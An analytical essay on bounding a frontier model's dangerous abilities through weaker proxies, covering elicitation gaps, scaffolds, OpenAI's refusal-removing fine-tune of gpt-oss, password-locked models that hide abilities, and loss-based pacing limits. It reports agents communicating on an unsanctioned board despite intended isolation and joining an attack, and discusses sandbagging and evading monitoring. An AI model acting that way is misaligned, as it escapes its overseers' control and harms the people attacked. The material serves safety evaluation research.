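Researchers compare help with a better model by converting both into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

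1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the second score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could give only a minimum for the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

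| Help | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Submitting the best-rated of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on clean science data and taking a majority vote | More than 6 on two science benchmarks, more than 2,000 on two maths benchmarks | 10% | More than 16 to 64 times |

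The last row shows how much the gain depends on the task. Extra training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, but a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A gain of 20 on one benchmark therefore doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the compute.

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now build several of the techniques into their models before release, so testers can't get the same gain by adding them again. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the gain from a newer technique, the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1. It fitted a curve relating compute to scores for OpenAI's earlier models, and used it to estimate that a model without reasoning training would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with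 a central figure of about 10, and roughly half of the gain came from letting the model think for longer.

Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built from, but it thought reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute. A developer who counted only raw compute would have considered this a small step. Yet a test of GPT-4o with help equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute would probably have underestimated o1's abilities.

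A successor's users will have tools too, which the simple version of the argument ignores. Suppose that, on the dangerous task, the testers' help is worth a 20-fold increase in effective compute and the users' help is worth a 5-fold increase. If the gains multiply, the test covers a successor with up to four times the proxy's effective compute. If users later find help worth a 10-fold increase, the test covers a successor with only up to twice the proxy's effective compute.

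This calculation also assumes that help is worth as much to the successor as to the proxy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as something that can change with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes its results for the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer's gain over the older LSTM design was about 6 in very small training runs and 28 in runs with a hundred times the compute. Extrapolation puts the gain at about 91 at the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017.

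Those figures compare two designs, but fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) trained small language models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to improve their puzzle-solving. Models pretrained on more games improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and the researchers found the same pattern in a model trained on mathematical text. Testers who fine-tune a weak proxy may therefore underestimate how much the same fine-tuning would improve a stronger target.

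### How much help has raised scores

METR (2024) made an early attempt to measure the elicitation gap, using 195 fairly easy agent tasks. GPT-4 straight from pretraining succeeded at about 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded at 30%. METR then gave the released version better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

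METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, and it did not choose its test tasks to represent dangerous abilities. It was clearer that testing a model before such training can badly underestimate its abilities.

Another way to estimate the gap is to examine failed attempts. METR reviewed 152 failed attempts by an agent based on GPT-4o and judged 51% of them spurious, meaning that general improvements in training or scaffolding could probably fix them. Another 45% reflected real limits, and the rest needed fixes specific to the task.

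METR then manually corrected one kind of mistake, sudden jumps to unsupported conclusions, in ten failed attempts. It rewound each attempt to the point of the mistake and had the model choose again until the mistake was gone. Four of the ten then succeeded. Three of the other six got stuck repeating the same action, so fixing one problem sometimes only led to another. The share of spurious failures is therefore a poor estimate of how many tasks better elicitation would solve.

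METR estimated that about 70% of the early o1 checkpoint's failures were spurious. According to OpenAI, the checkpoint seemed to do worse than the best public model when both used a simple scaffold. After METR adapted the scaffold and let the agent choose among six options at each step, the checkpoint seemed to beat the public model's simple-scaffold score. Because these first efforts had helped so much, METR did not consider the result a good upper bound. If each round of help still raises the score substantially, the testers haven't found the model's limit. METR had also said of o1-preview and o1-mini that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

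### Whether better scaffolds were available

By 2026 many programmers used models through Claude Code and Codex, scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that these products drove much of the improvement in what AI could do in practice, more than better models did, and that METR's own scaffolds were almost certainly worse. If so, METR's time horizons would be too low.

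METR (2026) compared Claude Code with a simple METR scaffold using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with a more elaborate METR scaffold using GPT-5. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat the METR scaffold in 50.7% of samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also quadrupled the amount of text that Opus 4.5 could process in Claude Code, which barely changed the preliminary result.

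In its November 2025 tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that the Codex scaffold did significantly worse than its own, with a time horizon of less than an hour, although the two did not run on exactly the same tasks. One explanation is that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a task by offering to do more, even though there was no user to reply.

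These results answer the objection for METR's tasks, but a better scaffold may still exist. The Naptime scaffold, which greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score, is specialised for finding software flaws, whereas Claude Code and Codex are general programming tools. For a dangerous task, testers should therefore try scaffolds designed for that task as well as popular products.

### METR's composite agent

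Testers can also combine the best results of many agents, as METR did to find the limits of its own tests. The combined results had a horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The composite overstates what any of these agents can do because its successes are selected after the results are known. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of solving a task, and each tries once. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, so the composite will probably get credit for a task that every agent usually fails. Some of the successes may also have involved cheating. METR doubted that anyone could build a composite that performed nearly this well with only one attempt per task.

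The exaggeration is smaller for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked, because they can run all the agents on a software flaw and keep whichever exploit succeeds.

Even this generous proxy didn't clearly bound the abilities of the next generation of models. About four months later, the central estimate for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview was above 10 hours, even allowing for METR's change of tasks, though the uncertainty is wide. A composite scores nothing on tasks that every existing agent fails, and a better model may solve some of them.

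### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of the model it could, as a stand-in for versions others might make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

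The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero. The ordinary version had scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the score the researchers used as an expert baseline.

For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. They compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. The fine-tuned model was one point better than o3 on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, the two were about equal on average.

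In cybersecurity, training the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges raised its score on harder, professional-level challenges by no more than chance could explain. The model still scored below o3, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals gained nothing because the model had never refused these tasks, and web access helped little. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

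Wallace and colleagues tried several other kinds of help, including training on another model's successful solutions, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

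OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not disclose them.

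Without the thresholds, outsiders can't check how much room for error the result left. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on finding errors in protocols, seemed especially important to the rating. OpenAI cited o3's failure to reach the baseline on that test as evidence, but modestly better elicitation might have affected the rating.

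The proxy also didn't cover attackers better equipped than the one OpenAI had imagined. For example, METR was not asked to consider a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published the result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their scaffolds were simple, that their training data included no real undiscovered software flaws, and that someone could restore the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying these improvements for years.

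Even so, this was a much better basis for a release decision than a test of the ordinary model, whose refusals would have hidden most of its knowledge of biological threats.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Testers rarely know how much ability their methods have missed. Some researchers have therefore hidden an ability on purpose and checked whether elicitation recovers it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to use an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

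Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the whole ability without the password. It could also recover abilities locked with a different password. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning still often worked, though they warned that elicitation may be unreliable in that situation.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the abilities harder to recover. Better prompts still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. A developer who relies on prompts alone therefore has a weak case for an upper bound on what an agent can do.

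These experiments are evidence that fine-tuning can bring out an ability a model already has. They are less informative about a model that underperforms on purpose, since it may hide its abilities in ways researchers have not thought to imitate. They also do not show that fine-tuning can give a weak model an ability that only a stronger one has.

### What help may fail to supply

The simplest example is repeated attempts, which can make up for a weaker model's lower success rate only if that rate is not too low. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, a hundred attempts raise the chance to 87%, more than the 50% a stronger model might achieve on its first attempt. With p at 0.01%, a hundred attempts raise it only to 1%. The stronger model might still succeed half the time, because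 it has learned something that the weaker one almost never produces by chance.

Help of this kind multiplies the weaker model's existing success rate, so if that rate is close to zero, even a large multiple of it is small. The testers would see a hundred failures and could easily take them as evidence that the successor couldn't do the task either.

METR's 2024 results suggest that a weaker model with more help can still fall well short of a stronger one. GPT-4 scored 38% with all of METR's help, and METR described its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same kind of help as comparable to the 26 points that OpenAI's post-training had added. That puts GPT-3.5 Turbo with help at very roughly 12%, far below the 30% that GPT-4 reached with the simplest scaffold, so using it to bound GPT-4's abilities would have set the bound too low. However, METR had developed its techniques mostly for GPT-4, so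 GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better with equal effort.

In the gpt-oss tests, help brought the weaker model close to o3 in biology, where the main obstacles were refusals and missing information. Help was not enough in cybersecurity, where the model lacked o3's general ability to carry out a long task and did not gain it from more practice at hacking.

Other evidence is more favourable to the method. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reviews studies in which models made up for less training by using far more compute when answering, although the compute needed to replace a given amount of training varied with the model's size and the task's difficulty. Some search methods helped weaker models the most. Snell and colleagues also predicted some jumps in ability by fine-tuning smaller models.

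Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. Shen and colleagues describe one study in which models without this training did at least as well as trained ones when both had many attempts at each problem. If that holds generally, an early version of a model given many attempts would be a good proxy for the same model after more reinforcement learning. But another study found that the training combined existing skills into new ones.

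Shen and colleagues studied this move by move in chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could strengthen correct moves that had been nearly absent, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. For the larger models, it improved success on a single attempt but had almost no effect on the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that chance further.

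Giving a weaker model many attempts therefore seems a reasonable substitute for some later post-training, but a riskier one for better pretraining. A developer can check this on its own tasks by giving an older model all the help planned for the new test, then seeing whether it solves the tasks its successor solved with ordinary tools. Average scores are not enough, because the helped model could match the successor overall but fail the few tasks that matter. If the successor solved dangerous tasks that the helped model never did, the developer has no good reason to expect the method to work for the next pair of models.

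### One agent and many

Tests usually give all this help to one agent at a time, but the target may be a large group of agents. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. It also found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Running one agent many times doesn't reproduce this, because each attempt starts from scratch. Suppose an attack has ten steps and an agent has a 20% chance of completing each one. A single agent completes the attack about once in ten million attempts, and twenty agents working separately still almost never succeed. If all twenty attempt one step at a time and share any solution before moving on, they complete the attack about 89% of the time. Real agents make similar mistakes and cannot always pass on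 their progress, so the true advantage would be smaller.

A time horizon measured on single agents would still not reflect the advantage, however good the scaffold. If users can run hundreds of agents together, the developer needs to test groups of agents that can share what they find.

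## Whether one number can say which model is more capable

Every proxy argument needs a measure of how far the target is from the proxy. A rule that requires a full retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute works only if someone can measure the increase, and a finding of "no material gain" is reliable only if a dangerous gain would show up in some score. Developers mostly use effective compute, pretraining loss, or an index that combines many benchmarks. Which of two models counts as more capable can depend on the measure used.

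### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, which is judged by how much compute an older method would have needed for the same result. Before training, the developer chooses the amount of compute and can estimate the efficiency from small models, though the efficiency may differ at a larger scale. After training, the developer can infer the efficiency from the finished model.

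Two models have "the same result" if they have the same loss or the same benchmark score, depending on what the developer measures. Effective compute is therefore a loss or benchmark score converted into units of compute, and it misses whatever the original measure misses. Epoch AI starts from benchmark scores. It combines the trend in leading models' abilities with data on their training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software.

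A developer that starts from loss can use the power law L = a × C^(−b) + c, where c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Solving for compute gives:

- effective C = (a / (L − c))^(1/b)

Because b is small, the result is very sensitive to errors. If b is 0.05, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers L − c by only about 7%. Suppose a new model's loss is 0.86 and the old one's was 0.90. Effective compute has then increased about fourfold if c is 0.3, but about eightfold if c is 0.5. Results from small models barely constrain c, so a developer could easily be unsure whether its new model has met a fourfold trigger.

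Compute that isn't adjusted for efficiency is a worse guide to capability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in a training run, often far fewer. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only if its compute exceeds 10^26 operations, though it also counts compute used for later fine-tuning.

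### Pretraining loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate loss. The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. This average is the loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity.

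OpenAI measures log-perplexity on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores are averages per token, the three models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

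A developer can use small models to forecast a larger model's loss before training, then measure it at any checkpoint during pretraining. Measuring loss requires no prompts or scaffold, so it largely avoids the elicitation problems that affect most capability tests. Loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks became too easy, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

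Losses are hard to compare between companies because each company measures loss on its own code. Even on the same text, the result depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one model's tokenizer divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other's into 20, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but not differences in the test data.

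A loss also doesn't directly measure what the model can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Benchmark indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks using a method from educational testing. Epoch AI gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty δ and a slope α, then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

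- predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases beyond that point. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect them. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As with IQ, the size of a point depends on the statistical model, so going from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as going from 150 to 160.

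The index reflects anything that affects benchmark scores, including post-training, tools and thinking time. However, evaluators can't calculate it until they can run the model on the benchmarks, and a model straight from pretraining may score badly because it has had little training in following instructions. The index also misses abilities that none of its benchmarks test.

The index cannot reliably rank models that are close together. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and o3-pro a score of 147.5 (interval 146.0 to 151.3). GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex score 155.1 and 156.2, and their intervals also overlap heavily.

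| Measure | Before training | During pretraining | After post-training | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Planned compute and an estimate of efficiency | Compute used so far | Efficiency inferred from results | Whatever the underlying score leaves out |
| Pretraining loss | Forecast from small models | Measured at any checkpoint | Does not reflect later gains | Post-training, tools, thinking time |
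| Benchmark index | Extrapolated from past models | Rough at best | Measured | Abilities that its benchmarks do not test |

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much loss can miss. They had almost the same pretraining loss, but Anthropic's internal index, which resembles Epoch AI's, gives them 127 and 149. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
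|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The losses come from OpenAI's data and the scores come from Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses with the scores. Epoch AI gave o3 a score of 147, which suggests that Anthropic's score is not an outlier.

Epoch AI found that leading models had improved by about 15 points a year on its index since April 2024. At that pace, a 22-point gap is almost a year and a half of progress. A developer who compared the models by loss alone would have treated o3 as practically the same as GPT-4o and relied on GPT-4o's test results for o3.

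The ranking can also be wrong. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Lorica attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that, at about the same time, developers were also giving models more computing power for answering and training them to write out their reasoning. Loss doesn't reflect any of these changes, so a bound based on it fails no matter which one contributed most.

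Loss ranks models more reliably when their post-training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. This is only one pair, but it suggests that a developer can use loss to compare two base models that will get the same post-training. For the finished models, the developer has to add an allowance for what post-training might contribute. Judging by o3, this allowance may need to be more than 20 points.

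Caputo (2025) anticipated this problem before o3 came out. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that most planned AI laws assumed more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were already turning to reasoning. The opposite assumption, that pretraining no longer mattered, would have been wrong a year later.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI published its losses in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

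During the slow period, OpenAI's models were improving quickly by other measures. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Scores on Epoch AI's index began rising faster in 2024, going from about 8 points a year to 15, while loss was still falling slowly. A forecaster who tracked only one of these measures would have missed the acceleration in the other.

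The break matters for any testing schedule fitted to the earlier data. Suppose a developer in February 2026 judged that its models would be safe until their loss had fallen by another 0.03. At the old pace, that drop would have taken more than 16 months, so a full test every six months would have seemed cautious, but at the new pace it took about ten weeks.

A fixed limit, such as a loss of 0.75, would not go out of date in this way, because it does not depend on how fast models approach it, but it is hard to know where to set it. Apart from GPT-4.5, the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, so it is hard to infer from them what a model with a much lower loss could do. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score on Anthropic's index rose by 10 points. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points, so no single conversion from loss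 to ability fits both.

People disagree about why the pace changed. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before, so a faster fall needs another explanation, such as better methods or a sharp increase in compute. AI may already be speeding up the research, as METR concluded about Anthropic.

gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer, in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that a backlog at OpenAI is the explanation to beat. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power it already had for several larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together, and its date matches the break. gw does not claim that this is definitely right,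 but criticises METR for leaving it out.

A third possibility is that the measurement is misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break but does not rule it out. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did not correct for the change, the newer models' longer tokens may have hidden some of the early progress. The estimate of the old pace would then be too low and the factor of seven too high. However, a tokenizer change in 2024 could not have produced the steep fall in 2026.

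The explanations lead to very different bounds for the next model. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new pace and in about two years and nine months at the old one. If gw is right, the pace should slow as OpenAI uses up the backlog, though a forecaster could not safely assume that it has already slowed.

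Anthropic's data could help separate these explanations, because gw's account depends on OpenAI's particular history. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 also had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A similar acceleration at both companies would be harder to explain by a backlog at OpenAI alone. Raschka wants to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

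### Whether companies should agree on a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses to support his proposal that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches an agreed milestone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques used to build AI systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, measuring how well models predict is a way to track progress at its source.

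*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare across companies, they do not correspond to tests a developer could act on, and they do not reflect advances outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so it is also hard to say how much improvement is left.

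Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project add that developers could manipulate the measure. They say someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and its loss on ordinary text would be poor. If one token in a thousand contained a Z, and the model gave each of them a probability of about two in a billion, its average loss would rise by about 0.02, enough to cancel nearly a year's progress at the old pace. They still think a temporary limit on loss would be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing development, and that it could be part of a better scheme.

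Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them:

- Loss does not show progress from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index.
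- A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

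Kaplan therefore proposes tracking, alongside loss, the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep supporting outside evaluators who can audit what developers do.

The disagreement is narrower than it may seem, because Pachocki also wanted other measurements and had already named the problem with reinforcement learning. Kaplan's measures cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but most of them become available later. A developer can watch loss during pretraining and stop training at that point. To find out whether a model can evade monitoring, the developer must first build one that might be able to, then succeed in eliciting that ability. This favours using loss as an early warning and the other measures for decisions about the finished model.

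Proxy arguments are also vulnerable to manipulation, because a company that wants to avoid a full retest benefits if its new model looks close to the old one. An evaluator who relies on loss would need to check the test data and the tokenizer, and confirm that the company had not trained the model in a way that artificially raised its loss.

### Equal averages and unequal skills

Even an accurate measure of general ability does not bound each particular ability. Consider an invented index that averages two skills, biology and hacking, with a hacking threshold of 70:

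| Model | Biology | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New model A | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| New model B | 15 | 85 | 50 |

All three models have the same average, but model B is far above the threshold. If an evaluator knows only that the new model's average is 50, its hacking score could be 100 and its biology score zero. Averaging more skills makes this worse. With fifteen skills, hacking could rise by 42 points without changing the average if each of the other fourteen fell by only 3. The Epoch Capabilities Index also compresses many scores into one number, though not by simple averaging, so models with very different strengths can end up close together.

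Real models are less uneven than the example because their skills tend to improve together. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared 34 models from ten companies on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation between the two scores was 0.72. The fitted line was:

- science score = 0.513 × coding score + 46.4

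The 95% prediction interval extended 16.2 points on either side of that line. For a model that scores 80% on coding, the line predicts 87% on science, but any score of about 71% or higher would be unsurprising. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on coding but up to 9.1 points apart on science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 13 points lower on science than its coding score predicted.

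The correlations were stronger within a single company, above 0.87 for companies with at least four models in the data. A proxy from the same developer is therefore probably a better guide than an equally ranked model from a competitor, though these correlations come from very few models and mostly from scores the companies reported themselves. A developer can also change its priorities. Relative to their coding ability, DeepSeek's models went from unusually strong at science to somewhat weak at it over four releases.

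More thinking time can change how strong a model is at science relative to coding, without retraining. Amin compared GPT-5.4 at its standard thinking setting and a much higher one. At the higher setting, its science score rose by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score predicted.

Separate benchmarks can also diverge over time. On three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such tight limits.

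Because of this divergence, an evaluator who measured distance with WeirdML would have underestimated progress at tasks with tools and many attempts, while one who used the general index would have overestimated progress at WeirdML. Only underestimating progress is dangerous when setting an upper bound, but an evaluator cannot know in advance which kind of task the harmful ability will resemble.

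To bound a dangerous skill from an index, the developer needs another allowance, u, for how far that skill can exceed the level the index predicts. If the index predicts a hacking score of 50 and u is 16 points, the bound is 66. Amin's interval gives a rough idea of how large u can be for two widely used benchmarks. The allowance may be larger for a skill that a developer deliberately trains, or one that few benchmarks measure.

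### Indexes for a single field

An obvious reply is to compare models on their ability in the dangerous field instead of their general ability. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index does this, and it put about four months of progress between the April version of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a field-specific index, a model's weakness in biology or history is less likely to mask great skill at hacking.

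Skills within a field can also be uneven. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a weakness in software from writing code that exploits it. The cybersecurity index mostly tests exploitation, and Epoch AI found no benchmark still hard enough to measure how well leading models find weaknesses in source code. Mythos Preview's lead on the index is therefore little evidence of how well it finds them.

The other evidence on finding weaknesses is mixed. After Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which has been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised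 four false alarms. The model's reputation for hacking therefore rested on finding weaknesses and at least one other skill, for which the evidence of a large gain was much stronger.

A field-specific index also has fewer benchmarks to average, so a fault in one of them affects the index more. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 real vulnerabilities, but its developers estimate that an attacker could use only 60–70% of them to run arbitrary code under the test's settings. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score. A model that scored 58% would have achieved about 90% of that maximum, although its raw score would suggest it had much more room to improve.

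Developers can reduce unevenness by narrowing the index further, for instance to only the ability to exploit web browsers. The narrower the index, the closer the comparison is to testing the target directly on the dangerous task. Such a comparison is more convincing than a general score, but it also needs the expert tasks, careful elicitation and finished model that a proxy argument was supposed to make unnecessary.
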